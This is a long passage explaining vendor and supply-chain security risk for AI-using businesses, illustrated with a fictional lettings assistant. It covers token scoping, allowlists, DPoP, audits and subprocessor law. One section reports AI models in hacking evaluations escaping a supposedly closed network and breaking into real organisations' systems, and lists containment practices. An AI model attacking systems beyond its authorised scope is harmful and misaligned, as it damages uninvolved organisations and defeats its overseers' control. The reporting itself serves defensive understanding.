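Aggregators save developers work. Priya Nair, the invented engineer at Pellam, can use one account instead of several to compare 20 models on made-up tenancy letters. Those letters contain nobody's details, so a leak would matter much less than if she had sent customers' letters. Rašić advises developers to specify exactly which providers may receive their requests.

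These apps don't always save users money. OmniGPT's Plus plan cost $16 a month and covered several companies' models, which could be good value for someone who wanted them all. But heise online reports that some App Store wrappers cost far more than subscribing to the AI provider directly. A cheap service may also supply a worse model. On one set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues tested.

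An aggregator can also hide a user's identity from the AI provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router replaces the customer's credential with one from its own pool of accounts before forwarding a request. A thief who broke into the provider would then find the prompt under the router's account. But the router's operator can still read the prompt and see which customer sent it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers in which 18 misused credentials passing through them.

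An aggregator offers this privacy benefit if it asks for few personal details and deletes prompts after forwarding them, but Marlow does neither. Its database links the tenant's name to every question, and the bank statement would identify the tenant to OpenAI anyway. A tenant who doesn't need several companies' models could use ChatGPT directly, so that one fewer company holds the statement.

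## Limiting what a compromised vendor can reach

When someone stops using a wrapper app, one fewer company can lose their data. A business that depends on dozens of vendors can't drop most of them, but it can limit what an attacker gains from breaking into each one.

### The odds with 40 vendors

If each of n vendors has a probability p of being breached in a given year, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Suppose Pellam, the invented letter-drafting assistant, has 40 vendors, each with a 2% chance of a breach (both figures are illustrative). The chance that none is breached is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 55%. With 20 vendors, it would still be about 33%.

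In practice, breaches aren't independent, because vendors often share vendors of their own. The second Fireworks intrusion began at a cloud provider, as Greig reported, and a break-in at such a provider can put many of its customers at risk at once. Suppose 20 of Pellam's vendors rent servers from one host, and half of each one's 2% risk comes from a break-in there that would expose all 20. The chance of at least one breach falls to about 46%, because some breaches would now coincide. But the chance of 20 breaches at once rises from practically zero to 1%, and Pellam would then have to replace 20 sets of keys in the same week.

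The formula also treats every breach as equally bad. Pellam could calculate its expected loss by multiplying the probability of each breach by its cost and adding the results. If a breach would cost $5,000 at each of 39 vendors and $2 million at the fortieth, which holds tokens for customers' mailboxes, the 39 together contribute $3,900 a year to the expected loss and the fortieth contributes $40,000. Dropping 20 of the 39 would reduce the expected loss by $2,000 a year, while restricting the mailbox tokens so that a breach cost half as much would reduce it by $20,000, even though a breach would be just as likely.

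### What Verizon's 48% counts

Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report, *2026 DBIR* (2026). The share was 30% in the previous edition and 15% in the one before, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). The latest edition covers more than 22,000 breaches from roughly the year ending in autumn 2025, a period that includes the Drift thefts but none of the 2026 cases.

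Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party. An open database doesn't count unless someone confirms that an outsider got the data. Verizon includes three situations in its third-party figure:

- An attacker enters an organisation's own systems through a flaw in a vendor's product, or through a backdoor planted in it, as at SolarWinds.
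- An attacker takes the organisation's data from a vendor's systems, by breaking into the vendor or by using the organisation's stolen login there.
- An attacker breaks into a vendor and uses its connection or credentials to get into the organisation's systems.

One breach can involve more than one of these. Verizon gives the Drift thefts as an example.

The figure includes product flaws, so it covers much more than the kind of breach described so far. If a company doesn't fix a known flaw in its firewall and an attacker uses it, the breach counts as having third-party involvement even though nobody attacked the firewall's maker. Exploited flaws were the starting point in 31% of the breaches for which Verizon tracked a starting point, so they may explain much of the 48%. The third-party share ranges from 32% in healthcare to 61% in manufacturing.

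The size of the increase is also uncertain, because Verizon added new contributors this year and collected more data in bulk from large extortion campaigns, which may have changed the mix of cases. The 48% is a share of breaches that happened, not the chance that a vendor will have one, so it can't replace the 2% in the formula.

### Narrow scopes

Verizon traced many of 2025's well-publicised cloud incidents to weak login security or to accounts with more access than they needed. Narrowing the scope of a token or key addresses the second problem by limiting what anyone holding it can do. For example, a sales chatbot's token could exclude access to support cases, and Cursor's read-only key kept the thief from changing the files in its shared bucket.

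Some platforms offer only broad scopes. A mail provider might let Tenbury, the lettings agency that uses Pellam, grant access to all of its mailbox or none of it. Tenbury could forward tenants' emails to a second mailbox and connect only that one, but somebody would have to maintain the forwarding rules.

When a platform offers fine-grained permissions, choosing among them takes time. Verizon calls making informed choices about cloud permissions under normal business pressure "an almost impossible task". In data from inside vendors' cloud systems, half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions remained after almost eight months. Only 31% of the vendors had fixed all of theirs.

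Companies also leave permissions wide because narrowing them can break things. If Pellam removes a permission that its monthly billing report needs, it may not find out until the report fails. Checking which permissions an integration has used recently helps, but a month of records could miss a job that runs once a year.

### Short-lived tokens

A token that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in an old backup. Short lifetimes would have made Gainsight's years-old tokens unusable.

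Access token expiry is much less useful if the thief also has the refresh token. Konthalapally's *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* reports that the Drift attackers stole both access and refresh tokens. An attacker still inside the vendor's systems can also take each new token as it arrives. Even a token that expires in an hour leaves plenty of time for an automated theft like the one at Cloudflare.

Renewing tokens often gives an integration more chances to fail. If each refresh token works only once and the reply containing the next one gets lost, the vendor may be locked out until the customer approves the connection again.

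### Network allowlists and Okta's blocked attempts

A network allowlist lists the internet addresses from which a service will accept a token. Okta's experience is the best evidence that one of these controls worked in the Drift thefts.

Okta used Drift, and the attackers had a stolen token for its Salesforce account. When they tried the token, Salesforce refused the connection because it came from an address that wasn't on Okta's allowlist, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that there had been a "short burst of attempts". Okta found them when it searched its logs after hearing about the Drift compromise, so the allowlist had apparently blocked the attackers before anyone at Okta knew of the attack. The attempts also matched details that Google later published about the attackers.

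This is Okta's own account, and Okta sells login security. But the account is easier to believe because the setting that stopped the attackers is part of Salesforce, not an Okta product.

Okta was also a Gainsight customer and says the attack did not harm it. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) credits the same controls, which the company had required of its critical online services since late 2023. But the piece describes no blocked attempt in the Gainsight case, so the attackers may not have had a working token for Okta.

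An allowlist can't stop requests from the vendor's own servers, where Klue's attacker could run code. It is also weak if the approved range includes addresses that anyone can rent from the same cloud host. Okta may have benefited from being one target among hundreds, since the Drift attackers had little reason to spend time on a customer that blocked them. If most customers used allowlists, attackers would have more reason to send their requests through the vendor's servers.

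Setting up an allowlist takes work from three parties. The vendor has to publish its IP addresses, as both Drift and Gainsight did. The service that holds the data has to support allowlists, and Okta says many services don't. The customer has to enter the addresses, a process CyberScoop describes as manual and often laborious. Okta also had to route its employees' connections through a private network with fixed addresses to restrict their access in the same way.

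The allowlist then needs maintenance. If Drift moved to a new host, its addresses would change, and the chat window would stop saving leads for every customer that had missed the announcement. If the sales team complained, an administrator might turn the allowlist off and forget to turn it back on.

### Tokens that need a private key

Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) is an addition to OAuth that ties a token to a cryptographic key, so that the token alone isn't enough. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out the standard, which is also known as RFC 9449. If Pellam used it for Tenbury's mailbox, it would work like this:

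1. Pellam's server creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and shares the public key, which can only check them.
2. Pellam asks the mail provider for an access token and attaches a proof. This is a short signed message containing the public key, the type of request, the web address it is for, the time and a unique ID.
3. The mail provider checks the signature and issues a token tied to that public key.
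4. Each time Pellam requests mail, it sends the token with a new proof, which now also includes a hash of the token.
5. The mail server refuses the request unless the proof is recent, matches the request and the token, and has a signature from the right key.

A thief who has copied only the token can't make the proof in step 4. Stealing an old proof as well is little help, because each proof works only for a short time and for one type of request to one address.

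Okta, whose products support DPoP, presents it as a defence against the kind of token theft seen at Drift. Whether DPoP would have worked there depends on where Drift kept its private key. The attackers had entered Drift's cloud environment and could have copied a key stored beside the tokens. If Drift had kept the key in hardware that never releases it, the attackers could have requested signatures only while they still had access.

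Refresh tokens are another weak point, because the standard ties them to the key only for apps that can't store a client secret securely, such as many phone apps. A vendor with its own servers normally renews tokens with its client secret instead, so a thief who had both the refresh token and that secret could request a new access token tied to the thief's own key.

Fett and colleagues describe a subtler attack on apps that run in a browser, in which malicious code in the app uses the private key without copying it and makes proofs dated in the future for later use. A server can reject these proofs by requiring each one to include an unpredictable value that the server has just sent. Even without that check, the proofs work only with an access token that existed when the code made them.

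Pellam couldn't turn on DPoP by itself, because the mail provider has to support it too. An older method, mutual TLS, makes both computers prove their identity with certificates when they connect. Okta's *How to Secure the SaaS Apps of the Future* says earlier attempts to bind tokens this way ran into problems with scale, deployment and ease of use.

### Spending caps, and one key stolen twice

A spending cap limits the bill for a stolen AI key if the owner sets it with the AI provider and the provider enforces it. A limit that only sends a warning email doesn't stop anyone, and a provider that adds up usage slowly may let a thief go well past the limit. At the earlier rate of $4,200 an hour, a $200 cap would stop a thief in under three minutes. The cap would also block the owner's own use of the key, so if Pellam's live product used the same key, a thief could take the product offline by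 spending the allowance. Pellam would do better to create a separate key, with its own cap, for each tool.

Suppose Pellam saves an AI key with its evaluation platform, and a thief steals the key. The thief runs up charges at that rate from 10pm Friday until Pellam notices 30 hours later. The key also gives the thief access to the leases Pellam has uploaded to its account with the AI provider.

Pellam could have put three controls on this key if the provider offered them: a scope that allows model requests but not file access, an allowlist containing only the platform's addresses, and a spending cap of $200 per calendar day. How much these controls limit a thief depends partly on whether the thief uses the key from outside the platform or runs code inside it.

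| Controls on the key | Thief elsewhere | Thief inside the platform |
|---|---|---|
| None | $126,000 in charges, and the leases | $126,000 in charges, and the leases |
| Narrow scope only | $126,000 | $126,000 |
| Allowlist only | Nothing | $126,000, and the leases |
| Cap only | Up to $600, and the leases | Up to $600, and the leases |
| All three | Nothing | Up to $600 |

(The 30 hours fall on three calendar days, so the thief could use the $200 allowance three times.)

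If this theft has a 2% chance of happening each year, the three controls reduce the expected charges from $2,520 a year to at most $12. They don't make the platform harder to break into, and they don't protect the letters Pellam has stored there for testing.

### Redaction when a program writes its logs

Controls on keys can't protect data that the vendor already has, or secrets left in that data. Redaction removes those secrets, and it works best as a program writes its logs, because then no unredacted copy exists to back up or share. Cursor, whose shared agent traces still contained credentials, has since started scanning its stored data for secrets, but a scan can find them only after they are stored.

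The program that sends a request can easily blank out the API key before recording the request in a trace, because the key is in a known place. A password in the middle of a settings file is harder to recognise. A safer design gives the coding agent a meaningless placeholder and has a separate program insert the real password as the request leaves. The trace then contains only the placeholder, unless the agent also opens a file containing the real password.

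Programs often keep more than one record, so Pellam's engineers might remove keys from the ordinary log but forget that a crash report saves the whole request, including the key. Redaction also makes faults harder to diagnose. If uploads fail because someone entered the wrong key, a log that hides every key won't show the mistake.

### Separate storage for each vendor

Pellam could give each vendor its own storage bucket, with a key that opens only that bucket. A thief who stole the evaluation platform's key could then read the test letters but not the invoices that Pellam shares with its accountants.

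According to David, Uber built a separate cloud environment for Fireworks. This may have kept the attackers away from Uber's other data, but the environment still held the drivers' licences. Separating data doesn't reduce how much of it a company stores in each place, so Pellam would also need to delete files once the vendor has finished with them.

Removing names and account labels makes the remaining data less useful to a thief. Arghire (2026) reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* that most of Notion's stolen transcripts could not be attributed. The text of a chat can still identify someone, however.

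Giving each vendor its own bucket means more copies of the same files and more keys to replace. A rushed employee may also undo the separation by giving a new vendor access to an existing bucket, and the mistake can go unnoticed because nothing breaks.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a real-looking key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Pellam could store a different one with each vendor, next to its working keys, and set an alert for any attempt to use one. The alert would also identify where the thief probably found the key. Dragos used the same idea when it put fake secrets in its prompts to discover break-ins at AI providers.

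Decoy credentials work because thieves tend to test what they steal. Cloudflare's first trace of the Drift attackers was their attempt to verify an invalid API token. Customers also send invalid tokens by mistake, so a failed attempt is easy to miss. An alert from a decoy is much harder to dismiss as a customer's mistake.

By the time the alert arrives, the thief already has the other keys. A careful thief may also recognise the decoy, and one who only wants access to AI models may ignore a cloud key. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that a vendor is safe. Pellam also has to keep a record of its decoys, or a new engineer may find one, try it and trigger an emergency response.

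### Rehearsed disconnection

David recommends practising how to cut off a vendor quickly. Unit 42's *A Day in the Life of a Security Defender* describes a security worker who follows a prepared procedure to revoke a compromised vendor's token and replace the related credentials. The worker can do this without the vendor's help, but never fully controlled what led to the attack.

A rehearsal at Pellam could begin with a list of every token and key its evaluation platform holds. The team would create replacements, revoke the originals at the services that issued them, and time the process. They would then check that the old credentials no longer worked and see which parts of Pellam's product had broken. If customers' letters depended on the vendor, the team would also need to test a substitute for it.

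This kind of test can reveal forgotten credentials, such as the administrator tokens that Zeabur missed after its August 2026 breach. A written list can also omit such credentials, and a team may notice only when a vendor it thought it had disconnected can still read data.

Common technical standards could make it faster to disconnect a compromised vendor. Okta is promoting one called IPSIE, which includes a standard way to revoke tokens and a way for applications to warn each other when an account is compromised. These features would help only where the vendor and the connected services support them, and they would not recover data already stolen.

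A realistic rehearsal may interrupt a service that customers pay for, as Cursor's emergency shutdown of internal services did. Pellam could practise on a test copy of its systems instead, but the forgotten keys are likely to be in the live systems.

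## Assessing vendors and subprocessors

Okta's allowlist stopped the Drift attackers because Okta had decided, well before the attack, that its critical online services needed one. Companies make such decisions through vendor assessment. They work out which vendors could do them the most damage, gather evidence about those vendors' security, and agree with them on what they must do if something goes wrong.

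### Finding and ranking the vendors

The team behind Pellam, the fictional letter-drafting assistant, could start with its invoices, which would show its cloud host and evaluation platform but not its free tools. The team would also have to check whose code runs on its website and which applications employees have connected to their work accounts, as a Vercel employee did with Context.ai.

Pellam should judge a vendor's risk by what data the vendor holds, what its keys and tokens permit, and whether its code runs inside Pellam's product. Price is a poor guide, since Pellam might pay more for office furniture than for a chatbot that can read every customer record. The risk can also change without a new contract. If Pellam starts sending real letters to an evaluation platform that used to receive made-up ones, the platform needs another review.

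### Questionnaires

Most assessors then send the vendor a questionnaire. Version 4 of the Cloud Security Alliance's CAIQ, a standard questionnaire for cloud companies, has 261 yes-or-no questions.

A vendor's answers to security questions are a written record of its claims, which can help in a later dispute. But the answers may be false, and even a true one can mislead. Before its 2022 breach, for example, CircleCI could have truthfully told customers that it encrypted their secrets. It is more useful to ask which employees and servers can decrypt the secrets, and how the vendor would detect improper decryption.

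### Reading a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion of a vendor's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

In a type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. In a type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. If a vendor's rule is to close a departing employee's accounts within a day, the type I auditor checks that the rule exists and would work if staff followed it. The type II auditor also picks some people who left and checks when their accounts were closed.

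Pellam should read more than the cover page:

1. The opinion. A "qualified" opinion means that the vendor fell short on at least one criterion.
2. The period. A report that ends in March can't cover a system launched in June.
3. The scope. Paradox.ai passed its audits while its contractors worked to lower standards than its staff. A report can also leave out the vendor's own suppliers, such as the cloud provider through which attackers reached Fireworks.
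4. The exceptions, which are tests that a control failed. A report can have several and still carry a clean opinion, so Pellam has to judge whether they matter. One account closed two days late is much less serious than a shared administrator password.
5. The customer's duties. The auditor may assume that customers turn on multi-factor login, and the vendor's controls may fail to protect a customer who doesn't.

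Auditors usually test samples, so they are much more likely to find common failures than rare ones. Suppose a vendor has 200 administrator accounts and the auditor checks 25 at random. If 20 accounts have weak passwords, the auditor has about a 94% chance of finding at least one. If the only weak account is a forgotten test login like the one at McHire, the chance of finding it is 12.5%.

### ISO 27001 and ISO 42001

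An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working process for managing security, in which the organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls, checks them and corrects faults. The certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly visits from the auditor in between. It contains no test results. Pellam should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the vendor chose and its reasons for leaving others out.

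ISO 42001 applies the same approach to AI, including how a company assesses the effects of its systems on people. Certification is weak evidence about whether an intruder could steal Pellam's keys.

Anthropic had a SOC 2 type II report and both ISO certificates in June 2026, according to StackPosture (2026). In October, researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into its internal systems in less than 12 hours. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) summarises Anthropic's confirmation that the researchers accessed some sales, personnel and IT data but no customer conversations or model weights. No audit can establish that a company has no flaws, so this doesn't prove that the auditors were wrong. Anthropic also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which a good audit should make more likely.

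### What the law requires along the chain

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which UK law largely copies, the lettings agency Tenbury is the controller of any tenants' details it puts into Pellam. Pellam is its processor, and Pellam's inference provider is a subprocessor.

Under Article 28, Tenbury may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protection. Pellam needs Tenbury's written permission to engage a subprocessor. Tenbury can approve each company separately or give general permission. If the permission is general, Pellam must tell Tenbury about planned changes so that Tenbury can object. Pellam must impose the same data-protection duties on the subprocessor and is fully liable to Tenbury if the subprocessor fails to meet them. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's regulators, said in an October 2024 opinion that controllers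 should have the identity of every company in the chain readily available.

Article 33(2) requires a processor to report a personal data breach to the controller "without undue delay" after learning of it, but sets no limit in hours. The controller usually has 72 hours to notify its regulator, but under regulators' guidance that period normally starts when the processor tells the controller. If the inference provider takes five days to warn Pellam and Pellam takes three to warn Tenbury, Tenbury can still report on time on day 11. A contract can set a limit, such as 24 hours for each company, though each company's time still starts only when it discovers the breach.

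The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has imposed stricter rules on financial firms since January 17, 2025. They must keep a register of their technology contracts. For services that support critical functions, they must also have the right to inspect the vendor, plan how they would leave it, and check important subcontractors. Regulators can directly oversee vendors they designate as critical. They designated the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

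NIST SP 800-161, a guide from the US government's standards institute, covers threats that data-protection law can miss. It deals with altered software and counterfeit parts as well as services, so an assessor following it would have reason to examine a package like LiteLLM even if its maintainers never received personal data. It also advises organisations to pass security requirements down to their suppliers' suppliers. US federal agencies use the guide, but it is voluntary for most private companies.

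### What OpenAI's contract gives a customer

OpenAI's data processing addendum, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the company to notify customers of breaches without undue delay, including breaches at subprocessors. OpenAI accepts liability for its subprocessors' actions as if they were its own, but only up to the limits in the main agreement. When the contract ends, OpenAI must return or delete the customer's data if instructed, except for data the law requires it to keep.

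A customer has the right to audit OpenAI at most once a year, and must pay for the audit and cause little disruption. Where the law allows, OpenAI can provide a summary of its audit reports instead. A company the size of Tenbury will probably never see more than that summary.

### Three approaches to subprocessors

OpenAI's July 2026 subprocessor list gives each company's purpose, the products it supports and the countries where it processes data. The 19 companies include cloud hosts and five that help with customer support. According to StackPosture, Anthropic had 18 subprocessors in June, including three large cloud companies and Stripe for billing. Google runs its Gemini models in its own data centres, so the outside companies on Google Cloud's list mostly provide support.

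OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all announce subprocessor changes, but customers may have to sign up to hear about them. OpenAI can announce changes in a blog post or in the product, and it emails only customers who subscribe. Anthropic tells customers to follow a news feed in its Trust Center. A post there on March 26, 2026 announced three additions, and a commenter in *Anthropic Subprocessor Changes*, an online discussion of the post, said the notice period was 30 days. In 2025, Google Cloud's terms required at least 30 days' notice before a new subprocessor started work.

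A customer has 30 days from notice to object to a new OpenAI subprocessor. OpenAI then looks for a commercially reasonable alternative. If the two sides can't agree within another 30 days, or OpenAI decides that no alternative is feasible, either side can end the affected services, and OpenAI refunds any prepaid fees for the remaining period. OpenAI's addendum doesn't clearly say that the new subprocessor must wait until the objection is settled. Under Google's terms, a customer could object by ending the contract within 90 days. A customer whose product is built on one provider's models can therefore do little about a new subprocessor except leave.

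Customers can sometimes limit their exposure to subprocessors more by changing settings than by objecting to a vendor. OpenAI's API customers with zero data retention avoid three of its listed subprocessors (Snowflake, Confluent and Cinder). OpenAI uses another, Merge, only for business users of ChatGPT who turn on connectors.

The lists also have gaps. OpenAI's list covers personal data that the company handles for API and business customers, so it may not include a vendor that records visits to OpenAI's own website, as Mixpanel did. The July list includes no web-analytics company. Customers of OpenAI's advertising tools have to check a separate list.

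Following the chain of subprocessors further soon becomes impractical. Superset's *Subprocessors*, a March 2026 list from a small software company, names 11 companies, including Anthropic and Vercel. A customer that also checked Anthropic's list would find up to 16 more, not counting Cloudflare and Stripe, which appear on both. Superset's list is still useful in an emergency. When Vercel disclosed its breach a month later, a Superset customer who had read the list would have known to ask whether any of their data was at risk.

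### Monitoring and leaving

An assessment goes out of date as the vendor changes. Monitoring only the names on a subprocessor list would miss some of these changes. OpenAI's April 2025 list gave 16 countries where Microsoft might process customers' data, and the July 2026 list gives 23.

Outside trackers can miss incidents too. On June 10, 2026, StackPosture listed no security incidents for Anthropic, although Anthropic had confirmed in April that it was investigating reported access to an unreleased model. StackPosture warns that the lack of a record is no guarantee. Some official schemes now ask vendors to carry out checks more often. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, requires vendors to review "persistently" whether their incident-response procedures work.

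A company may need to leave a vendor that has had no breach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. If Pellam depended on one of those models, it would have needed a tested replacement that day. An exit plan should also cover old data, because a vendor can still hold it after the relationship ends, as Mixpanel may have done with Pornhub's records.

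### Irregular's test machines

Ranking vendors only by their access to customer data can miss other risks. Irregular, which builds and runs tests of AI models' hacking skills for the models' developers, would rank near the bottom by that measure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the systems involved had no access to customer data. But Anthropic was running powerful models on those systems without their usual safeguards against misuse, and in 2026 some of those models broke into real organisations' computers.

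In the tests, each model's task was to break into a fictional company's machines on a closed network. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. When the models came across real systems, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have found the open connection sooner by checking for it before the tests or watching the logs during them.

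The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but neither company noticed until Anthropic started a review on July 23. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular warned OpenAI about a similar incident, according to OpenAI (2026). As in the Codecov and Okta breaches, a customer noticed the problem before the vendor did.

| Developer | Public by (2026) | What its models entered |
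|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Systems at three organisations |
| OpenAI | August 4 | A real website with the same name as the fictional target |
| Meta | August 6 | An outside service |
| Google | September 18 | Three companies' systems |

*Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) covers Meta's case. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first count, based on a July check of 141,006 test runs, was too low. A later search of about 481 million transcripts brought the total to four affected evaluations, all built by the same partner.

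On August 7 Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's case became public six weeks later. Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' incidents were one issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). A developer thinking of hiring Irregular in August could not have learned this from public statements. Ordinary breach clauses wouldn't have helped, since they entitle a customer to hear only about its own data.

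Constantin argues that four separate escapes would be evidence of what AI models can do, but one misconfigured environment is a supplier management problem. That is right about how the models got online, though Anthropic has also accepted that some of them behaved badly once there.

In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company admitted that its earlier security work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

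- Block internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- Ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, before the real tests begin.
- Tell the model what it may and may not attack.
- Watch each run as it happens and stop any that goes out of bounds.

These are much more specific than anything in a general security questionnaire. A clean SOC 2 report on a testing firm might not cover whether its test machines were online.

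OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation and incident notice. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given models internet access. The institute detected unauthorised activity on July 28 and contained it within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until August 3.

Outsiders still have to rely mostly on the companies' own accounts. US congressman Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic that nobody could evaluate its assurances while it withheld the logs. Anthropic has since described an agreement that lets METR, an independent evaluator, investigate with access to transcripts and staff. Such an investigation provides much stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but few customers could get a vendor to agree to one.

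### A reported route to Mythos through a contractor

People who work for a vendor may also be able to use a model before its release. *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, April 21, 2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic was then offering the model only to selected companies because of its hacking abilities.

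A group reportedly accessed Anthropic's Mythos model using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) adds in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* that the group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices from an earlier leak at the training company Mercor. If so, a breach at a different vendor helped the group gain access.

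The claim of access is well supported, because the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond that environment.

Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. An assessor who counted only the companies would have underestimated the risk.

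### Whether assessments predict breaches

In a 2020 survey by RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute, 84% of vendor-risk professionals said they used questionnaires, but only 34% said they believed the answers. RiskRecon sells security ratings, which compete with questionnaires, and disbelief doesn't show that the answers were false. Still, these doubts make questionnaires hard to defend as predictors.

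The evidence is better for measurements taken from outside an organisation. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues trained software on 258 features that anyone could observe, such as misconfigured servers and spam sent from an organisation's network. In a test using more than 1,000 incident reports, the software flagged about 90% of the organisations that had an incident and about 10% of those that didn't.

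Those rates sound more useful than they would be for a single decision, because most vendors aren't breached in a given year. With the illustrative 2% risk used earlier, 1,000 vendors would divide like this:

| | Breached | Not breached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 884 |

Only about 16% of the flagged vendors would have a breach. If Pellam dropped them all, it would lose about five good vendors for each bad one. But a flagged vendor would be nearly 70 times as likely to have a breach as an unflagged one, so the flags would be a good guide to which vendors to examine first.

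The method may work less well for the breaches that affect AI companies. Spam and badly configured servers might be signs of general neglect, but they wouldn't reveal an old GitHub token, as at Klue, or an employee who would fall for a phishing text message, as at Mixpanel.

These cases can't show whether assessment works, because the news rarely covers vendors that companies rejected. Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler all lost data through Drift, although security companies presumably examine their vendors more carefully than most. OpenAI announced wider vendor reviews after the Mixpanel breach, but outsiders may never learn whether those reviews prevent another one.

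### How much a small customer can demand

In April 2025 Patrick Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He wrote that incidents at vendors over the previous three years had forced the bank to cut off some of those vendors. He asked suppliers to put security ahead of launching new features and to replace yearly compliance checks with continuous evidence that their security controls work. He also warned about integrations that rely on access tokens, such as an AI calendar tool connected to company email, less than four months before the Drift thefts began.

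The letter is a fair criticism of ordinary vendor assessment, and it comes from a customer that can afford to assess vendors thoroughly. It also suggests that private pressure had not been enough, even from one of the world's largest banks. Tenbury has far less influence. It accepts Pellam's standard terms, Pellam accepts OpenAI's, and neither can realistically negotiate a 24-hour notice period with a large AI company.

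Small customers can benefit from the security reviews that large customers demand. A vendor that closes a security gap to pass a bank's review usually closes it for everyone, and one SOC 2 audit can serve thousands of customers who couldn't afford their own. This is a good reason to keep certificates, but a small customer benefits only if it uses the same product and settings as the bank.

Their better argument is that an assessment can be useful without predicting a breach. Okta didn't have to foresee the Drift break-in for its allowlist to work. Pellam would probably gain more from an afternoon of finding out which vendors hold mailbox tokens and limiting what those tokens can access than from collecting 40 completed questionnaires.
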